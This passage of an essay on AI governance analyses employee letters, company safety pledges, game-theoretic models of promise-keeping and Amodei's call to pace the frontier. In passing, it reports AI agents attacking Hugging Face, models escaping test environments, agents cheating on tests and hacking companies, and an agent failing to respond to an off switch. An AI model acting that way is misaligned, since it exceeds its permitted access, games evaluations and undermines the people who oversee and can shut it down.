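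Several of the 2026 signatories gave the same reason for signing. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the laboratories could see that the others wanted to slow down. The list could provide only part of this common knowledge, because nearly all the signatories came from four American companies.

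Common knowledge of who has signed can lead more people to sign. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in. If a senior scientist and ten colleagues are deciding whether to sign a letter, a colleague with a threshold of three signs once three names are visible.

| Colleagues' thresholds | Names at launch | Total after each round |
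|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | None | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | The scientist | 1, 3, 6, 8, 10, 11 |
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | The scientist | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | The scientist and the colleague with threshold 9 | 2, 5, 8, 11 |

If there are no names at launch, nobody signs, because every colleague is waiting for at least one other person to sign. If the scientist signs first, the two colleagues with a threshold of 1 follow. Those three names are enough for the colleagues with thresholds of 2 and 3 to sign, and this continues until all eleven have signed.

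In the third row, the two boldest colleagues are slightly more cautious and need to see two names before they sign. The scientist signs and nobody follows, so the total falls from eleven to one, although opinion in the department has hardly changed. If the organisers persuade one more person before launch, as in the last row, all eleven sign again. This is why organisers put so much effort into private recruitment, and why a short list is poor evidence that few people care.

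Real people don't have such tidy thresholds, and they care who has signed as well as how many. A junior researcher at Anthropic may need to see only Dario Amodei's name before signing. The growth of "Pacing the Frontier" is only weak evidence for a cascade, because the public list added fewer than 200 names in the five days after launch. A cascade may have happened earlier, while employees were sharing the letter privately, but nobody has published the order in which they signed.

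In October 2026, thezvi argued in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that a broader cascade was under way, with people who had hidden their worries voicing them after seeing others do so. He said that the Hugging Face incident and then Coxon's resignation had accelerated it. If he is right, the letter may have helped, but its influence is difficult to separate from that of the two events, which would have alarmed people anyway.

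### Who uses the number

Campaigners use signature totals to show momentum. The Future of Life Institute displays 134,015 signatures for its superintelligence statement and 31,810 for the pause letter. The superintelligence statement had about 700 signatures at launch, many from famous people. Almost all the later signatures came from members of the public, so the total is a much better measure of the campaign's reach than of expert opinion.

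The number of signatories makes an easy headline, and some reporters treated it as a measure of agreement. Axios wrote that "America's AI architects" were converging on a consensus that progress might soon demand a slowdown. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, also spoke of a "strong consensus". He had a point about how unusual it was for fierce rivals to sign together, but the signatures show agreement only among those who signed, and only on the need for tools. In the same article, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. A CNN report carried by ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), nevertheless presented the signatories as wanting one.

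Legislators seem to have picked up the letter's wording more than its signature count. On 3 September 2026, five state lawmakers behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) mentioned neither the letter nor its signatories, but cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. The employees had asked the government to help build the tools for pacing, whereas the lawmakers asked the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework of their own that third parties could verify, because government might be too slow.

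Members of Congress also seem to have reacted to events and personal persuasion. Representative Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the bill to halt advanced AI development, came to the subject through the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to thezvi. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, said that about six members came to a meeting he had planned with one. The letter may also have influenced legislators, but a long list of signatures is not enough to show that it did.

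The companies used the letter to support positions they already held. According to thezvi, Anthropic pointed to the signatures of its chief executive and senior staff, linked the letter to its own research from June and welcomed "broad agreement across the field". OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Altman, who was in Washington that week, said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. A company lobbying for government-led tools has a stronger case if it can say that staff across the industry want the same thing, even if it helped to write their request.

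### Publicity and regulatory capture

Many critics suspected that executives had signed the 2023 extinction statement both as advertising and as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. A large company can afford licences, audits and lawyers whose cost would ruin a small competitor, so it may welcome regulation that looks like a burden.

According to Huxiu, some academics and people in the industry made a similar charge against "Pacing the Frontier", suspecting that leading companies wanted to change the rules because they were losing their lead. The suspicion has some basis. Axios noted that Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been closing the gap with the leading American companies. An international agreement could slow those developers down.

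Defenders of the extinction statement answered that most of its signatories were academics with no AI product to sell. This is a good answer to the claim that the whole list was advertising, but the executives who signed could still have had commercial motives. Academics can also gain from signing, since it may bring attention to their field and lets them appear responsible without changing their own research. The same defence doesn't work for "Pacing the Frontier", because almost all of its signatories work for AI companies, and many presumably own shares in their employers.

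In his October post, thezvi offers a different defence, arguing that if companies wanted to profit from fear, they would not discourage their employees from discussing it, and worried employees would not feel they had to resign to speak. This counts against the idea that the companies invented the fear. But a company could easily welcome a mild letter it had helped write and still discourage franker remarks.

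Whether the charge of regulatory capture is fair depends mostly on what kind of pacing the companies eventually support. Limiting only the largest training runs would make the leading companies wait while smaller rivals caught up, whereas requiring an expensive licence for every developer would benefit the leaders. The letter doesn't specify which kind of pacing it means, and some signatories were worried about capture. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposes regulatory capture, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands. A company would be much harder to accuse of seeking capture if it backed a specific design that let its rivals catch up.

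## What companies promise, clause by clause

When OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed pacing in general terms in July 2026, they gave outsiders nothing to check. Company commitments are more specific, though some are much more specific than others. To see how much a commitment requires, it helps to look for five parts:

- the **trigger**, which is the event that brings the promise into play
- the **promised act**
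- the **deadline**
- the **judge**, meaning whoever decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the company has done enough
- the **escape clause**, which is any wording that lets the company do less without breaking its word.

Halden, the hypothetical company, promised outside tests and specified a trigger (a new frontier model), an act and a deadline, but it didn't say who would judge whether those terms were met. In practice, Halden decides which models count as frontier models and who counts as an expert. The promise has no escape clause, but Halden hardly needs one while it controls these definitions.

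### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The most drastic promise is in OpenAI's April 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions.

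The charter gives an example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but nobody can measure such a chance. The promise would apply if OpenAI's forecasters put a rival's chances at 55%, but not if they put them at 45%. OpenAI must also decide whether the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that the rival isn't. In a close race, OpenAI could also sincerely believe that it was ahead, and then the promise wouldn't require it to help anyone.

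The promised action is vague too. To stop competing, OpenAI might only have to end its largest training runs, or it might also have to withdraw its products from sale. Assistance could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over computers and staff. OpenAI left these details to "case-by-case agreements", so the rival would also have to agree to the terms. Still, none of the later texts contains a promise to stop competing in order to help a rival.

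### The eight White House commitments

The companies that signed at the White House in July 2023 made promises meant to ensure that their products were safe before release, according to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023). None of the eight commitments includes a promise to hold back unsafe products. A company that tested a model, found that it could help somebody build a weapon and released it anyway would still have kept its promise to test.

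| What the companies promised | Operative words | Relevance to existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities | "commit to" | High |
| Share information about dangers with governments and one another | "work toward" | High |
| Protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft | "invest in" | High |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | "incent" | Some |
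| Help users recognise AI-made sound and images | "develop and deploy" | None |
| Publish what models can and cannot do | "publicly report" | Some |
| Study harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | "prioritize" | Little |
| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | "develop and deploy" | None |

The testing commitment is the most relevant to extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* notes with approval that it covers biological and cyber dangers and a model's ability to replicate itself. A model that could copy itself onto other computers would be much harder to shut down. The last commitment is to build more AI, which the companies would have done without the pledge.

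Several of the pledges are worded so loosely that a breach would be almost impossible to prove. A company that spends slightly more on security has met a pledge to invest in it, and one that holds a single meeting with a rival has met a pledge to work toward sharing information. The White House described these as commitments that the companies had "chosen to undertake immediately", according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*. The work is open-ended and has no completion date, so a promise to start immediately is a weak deadline.

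The promises cover only models beyond the industry frontier, but it is unclear whether that frontier stays fixed at July 2023 or moves as new models come out. If it stays fixed, the promises cover nearly every important model since. If it moves, a company in second place could release a dangerous model and argue that the promises don't apply because a rival already sells a more powerful one. The fixed reading is more natural, since the companies named GPT-4 and Claude 2, which existed at the time, among the models that a new one had to surpass. But they also wrote of the "current" frontier, which leaves some room for the other reading.

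The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Regulation may have seemed close in September 2023, since the White House described the commitments as steps to take while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". The commitments named no outside judge, so each company was left to assess its own conduct in the meantime. Later scoring exercises tried to measure how well the companies complied.

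### Seoul and the promise not to build

In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. The only other promise of restraint in the five texts is in the OpenAI charter.

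The trigger depends on where the company sets the threshold and whether it judges its safeguards good enough. One company might set the threshold at a model that helps a novice make a dangerous virus, while another might set it at a model that helps trained biologists do something they couldn't do otherwise. Signatories agreed that thresholds should reflect input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", but they gave nobody outside the company a veto.

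Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, told the public that companies would hold back models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", according to ETCentric. Her summary left out that each company would decide for itself what was sufficient. Someone who heard only her version could easily assume that the signatories had agreed on a common safety standard, which they had not.

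The promise not to develop a dangerous model is also difficult to apply in time, because a company often learns what a model can do only after training it. The signatories agreed to assess risks before and during training as well as at deployment. To do this, a company could train in stages and stop when an early version came too close to a threshold. If it tested only the finished model, it could still withhold a dangerous one, but the model would already exist and someone could steal it.

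In one escape clause, the signatories wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science was changing. That could justify weakening almost any commitment, though they also promised to publish changes and their reasons. Another clause lets them withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but they agreed to share more detail with governments.

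The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 was the easiest to check, because outsiders could look for the framework on a company's website. They had no similar way to check the promise not to build, since a company that never reports crossing its own threshold appears to have kept its word.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six executives signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026. The full name comes from Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and some reporters used only the second half. The executives signed for Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign.

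Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduced most of the wording. Each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and should ensure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
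3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking responds to real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models got out of their test environments. The clause comes closer to promising a result than anything else in the five texts, but the companies promised only controls "to ensure" that models do not hack. If a model broke into a bank, its developer could say that it had robust controls and that they failed.

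An auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Inadequate controls could therefore pass if they work as the company planned. A good auditor might well object, but the signatories did not promise to ask whether the controls are sufficient. They also did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so each company can pick its own.

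A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments doubted that the page was a commitment. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the official objected that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and said any government lawyer would strike out those words because nobody could show them to be false. The word "will" appears only where the companies agree to hold regular meetings about standards. This criticism is a little too harsh, because the page ends with a promise, though a clumsy one, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the promise has no deadline, so a company without an auditor can always say it hasn't hired one yet.

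Other critics focused on what the signatories left undefined. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" have no definition or measure, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said that companies could define safety on their own terms and faced no consequences for a breach. Tom Wheeler, writing for the Brookings Institution, similarly argued in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to set the scope of their own oversight.

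The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, wasn't quite fair when he summarised the accord as an agreement among companies not to be regulated. He had a better point about pacing. Earlier in September, Dario Amodei had called for slower development and for embedded evaluators (outside assessors with standing access to a company's systems), and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him. Two weeks later, all three men's companies signed the accord, which mentions neither a slowdown nor standing access.

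Trump argued that the accord was the best way to balance progress with safety (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audits (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei was more guarded and told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

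Zuckerberg's argument is the strongest of these. Frontier companies currently do much of their own safety testing. Under the accord, all six would have to let an outsider examine that testing and report to directors who are supposed to be independent. Directors who receive a written warning would find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing. So the accord could achieve something despite its vagueness, if the companies choose demanding auditors and use their meetings to agree on what its terms mean.

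### The Paris Call

Ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report on the Canadian government's announcement. Hugging Face signed alongside OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it in July. Four research and civil society groups also signed, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

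The United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Amazon did not sign. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but their countries are not among the six that signed, and the European Union had no official representative there, according to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Of the six companies behind the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. They are also the only companies to have signed all four joint commitments since 2023.

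The signatories jointly committed to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, hold everyone in the industry to principles of responsibility, and build systems for sharing information and early warnings. Developers have more concrete duties. They are to disclose what their models can do and the known risks, support independent evaluations, and create ways to shut a model down.

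Accounts differ on how firmly the developers accepted these duties. Arab 48 reported that the declaration "calls on" developers to perform them, whereas Libnanews wrote in *International security of the AI* (2026) that developers "undertake" to do so. If Arab 48's wording is accurate, this part of the Paris Call is a request that the companies addressed partly to themselves.

Reporters also described the shutdown promise in two ways. BetaKit wrote that companies had committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong, while Arab 48 described a promise to develop mechanisms for doing so when necessary. The second promise requires companies to build an off switch but not to use it, and someone still has to decide when a shutdown is necessary. Even so, a working switch would be useful. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had to pause testing in September after an agent failed to respond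 to an off switch.

The Paris Call is more explicit about existential safety than the White House Accord because it covers loss of control. Companies should also warn one another about serious incidents, including cyberattacks and losses of control. Signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard form in a public directory. Under the White House Accord, auditors report to a board committee, and the companies did not promise to show those reports to anyone else.

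*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks teeth, and notes that the signatories share no risk limits. Two companies could therefore run the same standard test on equally dangerous models, publish the same alarming score and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its promise. The French presidency's announcement also included no timetable or system of sanctions, Libnanews reported.

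The hosts answer that these dangers cross borders and that no state or company can manage all of them alone, so governments and developers need common tests and a way to warn each other. President Macron also wants developers to take responsibility for what they build. Starting with common tests makes sense, because companies can hardly agree on a limit while each measures risk in its own way, and common standards would let outsiders compare models. The argument would be more convincing if the signatories had set a date for the common framework, or if more of the leading developers had signed. Others can still sign the declaration, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to raise AI during his country's G20 presidency in 2027.

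### From restraint to process?

Suppose Halden had signed all five texts. Its newest model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the filters meant to block those answers fail half the time.

The OpenAI charter would matter only if a rival were close to AGI. Under the 2023 White House commitments, Halden would have to test the model and publish a report on it, and could then release it. The Seoul commitments would stop the release only if Halden had set a threshold covering this ability and admitted that its safeguards fell short. Under the White House Accord, the internal team, the auditor and the board committee should all notice the faulty filters, and Halden would have to fix them, though it did not promise to keep the model off the market in the meantime. The Paris Call would require Halden to disclose the danger, let outsiders test the model and be able to shut it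 down.

Only the Seoul commitments of 2024, which include the promise not to build, could keep this model from the public. Both of the 2026 texts are about process: testing, reporting, auditing and warning. The texts suggest that companies moved from promising restraint to promising process between 2024 and 2026, but this doesn't describe the whole period, because the White House commitments of 2023 were already entirely about process.

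The newer texts do not cancel the older ones. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all signed in Seoul, and nothing in the White House Accord releases them from their promises there. Some companies have since rewritten their own safety frameworks, which may matter more than anything they signed jointly. The change in emphasis could also reflect who initiated each text. OpenAI wrote its charter alone, and the British and Trump governments wanted very different things from the companies they invited.

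A promise about process is not always weaker than a promise of restraint. Halden can keep its promise of restraint forever by setting its thresholds high enough, but it can't easily pretend to have an outside auditor. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2024 that evaluations are meaningless unless somebody has the power to block a dangerous release, ITPro reported. That seems too strong, since a published test result could alarm customers or persuade a government to step in. But no company promised in either of the 2026 texts to hold a model back because of what an evaluator found.

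| Text | Trigger | Promised act | Deadline | Who judges | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A safety-minded rival comes close to AGI first | Stop competing and assist the rival | None, though a two-year forecast serves as an example | OpenAI | Details depend on case-by-case agreements |
| White House commitments, 2023 | For promises about models, a model beyond the frontier | Test, share information, protect weights, report | Immediate start, no date for finishing | Each company | Loose verbs; promises lapse once similar regulation is in force |
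| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's own thresholds | Do not develop or deploy the model | February 2025 for the framework, none for restraint | Each company, with outside input | Approaches "may evolve", with public reasons |
| White House Accord, 2026 | A company trains and deploys frontier models | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee | None | The company, its board and an auditor it chooses | None in writing, but key terms have no definition |
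| Paris Call, 2026 | A company develops advanced models; for warnings, a serious incident | Disclose risks, support outside tests, share warnings, build shutdown mechanisms | None | Outside evaluators assess the models, but nobody has the job of judging compliance | Sensitive results can stay private |

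## When it pays a company to keep its promise

None of the five company texts sets a penalty for breaking its promises. A company that keeps a promise when doing so is expensive must have some other reason, and economists have a fairly simple account of what that reason could be.

### Cheap talk and commitment

Economists call words *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by saying them or going back on them. Halden's chief executive can tell a newspaper that the company would never release a dangerous model, whether or not she believes it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a listener can still learn something from cheap talk if the speaker wants roughly what the listener wants, but learns less as their interests diverge. If two friends are trying to meet at a station, "I'm by the clock" is believable because neither gains from lying. "We're slowing down" is harder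 to believe from a company in a race, because the company would like its rival to slow down whether or not its own claim is true.

A commitment changes what the speaker will later want to do. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its promise to stand and fight becomes believable. Halden could make a milder commitment by giving $500 million to a neutral party, which would keep the money if Halden released a model without outside tests.

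Most pledges fall in between. The company has no deposit to forfeit, but if it breaks a public promise it may lose customers, staff or the goodwill of a regulator.

### The gain, the chance and the loss

Suppose Halden would gain an amount *g* by breaking its promise. Someone would catch it with probability *p*, and it would then lose an amount *L*. Breaking the promise is worth *g* − *pL* on average, and keeping it is worth nothing extra. On money alone, then, Halden keeps its promise when

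*g* < *p* × *L*

Suppose that skipping the outside tests would get Halden's model to market two months earlier, which is worth $200 million, and that being found out would cost the company $500 million in lost contracts.

| Chance of exposure (*p*) | Expected loss (*pL*) | Gain (*g*) | Halden does better to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | $200 million | Break the promise |
| 30% | $150 million | $200 million | Break the promise |
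| 40% | $200 million | $200 million | Do either |
| 60% | $300 million | $200 million | Keep the promise |

Exposure here means that outsiders can show Halden broke its word, not just that they suspect it. For a promise to "invest in" security, *p* is close to zero, so even a very large *L* makes little difference.

The gain from breaking a promise also changes over time. Two months' head start might be worth $200 million in a quiet year and $1 billion when a rival is about to release something similar. In the second case, Halden would break its promise even if it were certain to be exposed. A company that has kept its promises when it had little to gain by breaking them has therefore given us little evidence about what it will do when the gain is large.

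We can use the same arithmetic to work out when a pledge is the reason for good behaviour. Suppose that if customers found out Halden had skipped the tests, it would lose $300 million without a pledge and $500 million with one. With a 50% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $150 million without the pledge and $250 million with it. If Halden would gain $200 million by skipping the tests, it would skip them without the pledge but run them with it. If the gain were only $100 million, Halden would run the tests even without the pledge, and if it were $400 million, Halden would skip them despite the pledge.

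*L* includes only what Halden itself loses. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people, and nobody could collect a fine after human extinction. So any penalty has to come after the breach but before a disaster. An executive who would be ashamed to break their word suffers part of the loss even if nobody finds out, but rivals can't see how large that part is, so they can't safely rely on it.

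### A race between two companies

Halden's gain from breaking its word also depends on what its competitors do. Suppose Halden has one rival, and each company chooses whether to slow down for safety or to race. This table shows illustrative payoffs, with Halden's first in each cell and the rival's second.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Halden slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Halden races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

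If the rival slows, Halden gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, Halden gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for Halden either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

Restraint can survive if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows down until it sees the other race, then races in every later round. A company that races first gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Let *d* be the weight it puts on the next round compared with the current one, which will be low if the company is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. The later losses add up to 2*d* / (1 − *d*), which exceeds the immediate gain of 2 when *d* is above one half. At *d* = 0.8, for example, the later losses come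 to 8. If the rival would notice a breach only some of the time, the chance of its noticing must in that case be at least a quarter for the expected loss to cover the gain of 2.

This result may not hold in a race to build very powerful AI. If Halden believes that whoever finishes first wins everything, it has no later rounds to lose, so *d* falls towards zero just when restraint matters most. Cooperation also fails if both companies can foresee which round will be the last. Each expects the other to race in that round, so neither gains by holding back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

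The table may also be too gloomy. A company that races alone might build something that destroys everyone, itself included. If this danger cuts the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 2, Halden prefers to slow down as long as it expects its rival to do the same. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, calls this situation "Trust". Both sides would like to pause, but each fears that the other won't. The preprint also describes situations in which both sides pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Which of these situations a company is in depends partly on how dangerous its executives think the technology is.

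### "I slow if you slow"

If Halden promises to slow down whatever happens, its rival gets 3 for slowing and 5 for racing, so it races and Halden gets nothing. Suppose Halden instead promises to slow down if its rival does and to race otherwise. The rival now gets 3 for slowing and 1 for racing, so it slows. If it races anyway, Halden gets 1, the same as it would have got without the promise.

All of this assumes Halden can see what its rival is doing. If it can't, the rival can announce a slowdown, carry on in secret and collect 5. Suppose Halden thinks the rival is honest with probability *q*. Accepting the deal is then worth 3*q* to Halden on average and staying out is worth 1, so it should accept only if *q* is above a third. If falling behind would be a disaster for Halden, worth −4 instead of 0, *q* has to be above about 71%.

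Anthropic came close to making a conditional commitment in a June 2026 essay about AI systems that design their own successors. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided its closest rivals verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This is a forecast of its own behaviour rather than a promise. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and it planned to spend the following months discussing options for coordination with other companies, researchers and policymakers.

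The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more detailed scheme. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other developers. They would then pause development of similar models until the danger had been investigated and reduced to an agreed level.

Checking compliance from a distance would be very hard. The New Indian Express compares the problem with nuclear arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't reliably detect them, and the later SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

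### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of companies that can choose whether to make such a deal. Two companies race to develop a dominant AI system. In each round, a company either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The companies divide a small market during the race, and the first to finish wins a far larger prize. A company that skipped precautions may lose all its winnings in a disaster.

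The outcome depends on the probability of disaster. At the speed the researchers used in their main examples, there are three ranges:

- Below about 33%, two careless companies do better on average than two careful ones, because they reach the prize so much faster.
- Between about 33% and 78%, both would do better if both were careful, but carelessness still spreads as companies copy whichever strategy is earning more.
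- Above about 78%, carefulness spreads without any help.

The researchers then let companies promise each other to take precautions. A promise takes effect only if both make it. If one breaks the promise, the other can punish it by slowing it down, though this also slows the punisher somewhat. A company that never promised can take risks without being punished.

In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful companies promise to be careful, keep their word, punish cheats, and race against anyone who won't sign. Because they refuse to be careful alone, a company gains no advantage by staying out of the deal. At higher risks, companies that are careful without any agreement take over. Cheats appear when punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat. The results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing.

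When the risk is low, companies do best by declining to sign and racing ahead. Han and colleagues regard this as an advantage of their scheme over a rule that punishes all risk-taking, which would suppress innovation that benefits companies overall. Under their scheme, regulators also wouldn't need to know in advance how risky the technology was, which is usually hard to tell until people are using it.

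These results do not support pledges like the White House Accord. In the model, companies choose whether to sign, but a partner always notices a breach and can punish it. The researchers suggest using legal contracts to enforce the promises. They also assume that a disaster destroys only the careless company's own winnings. Under that assumption, a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable, which would be absurd if the disaster were human extinction. The companies in the model also race in pairs and copy successful strategies within a large population, whereas only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI. Han and colleagues expect a version with more players to give the same general picture.

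### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He didn't ask companies to stop training models, and he proposed three steps:

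- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify the other's compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. In the race game, evaluators raise *p*, the chance that somebody notices a breach. Amodei described them as the key to verifying any promise about pacing. Evaluators don't slow development themselves, and Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone.

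The replies came quickly. Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). He gave no date, saying only that OpenAI would share more soon. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and suggested that AI companies review one another's models, but he did not explicitly commit xAI to outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis also agreed, according to Huamani's Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), which does not attribute any specific promise to him.

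| | Agreed with pacing | Promised embedded evaluators | Promised to slow down alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes, immediately | No |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes, without a date | No |
| Musk (xAI) | Yes, in three words | No | No |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Yes, by report | None reported | None reported |

The New Indian Express wrote that the heads of all three rival companies had endorsed the essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* was more careful, pointing out that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan in his reply. Everyone in the table agreed with the idea of pacing, and two promised to let in outsiders who could check on it, but none promised to slow down.

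Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all of Amodei's proposals, even the promise about evaluators, benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. If Karpf is right, *L* is small, because a company that can rewrite its promise in advance may never have to break it. Still, withdrawing the evaluators after such a public announcement would probably embarrass Anthropic, and it would be harder now that OpenAI has made the same promise.

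Amodei's approach to China is a stranger form of "I slow if you slow". He wants the United States to seek coordination with Beijing while also limiting China's access to chips, which would widen the American lead. The New Indian Express argued that this assumes the laggard won't stop sprinting. It cited the preprint's finding that a laggard stops when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that sets its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Export controls could still gain time if Beijing refuses any deal, but they are unlikely to make Beijing trust one.

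### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

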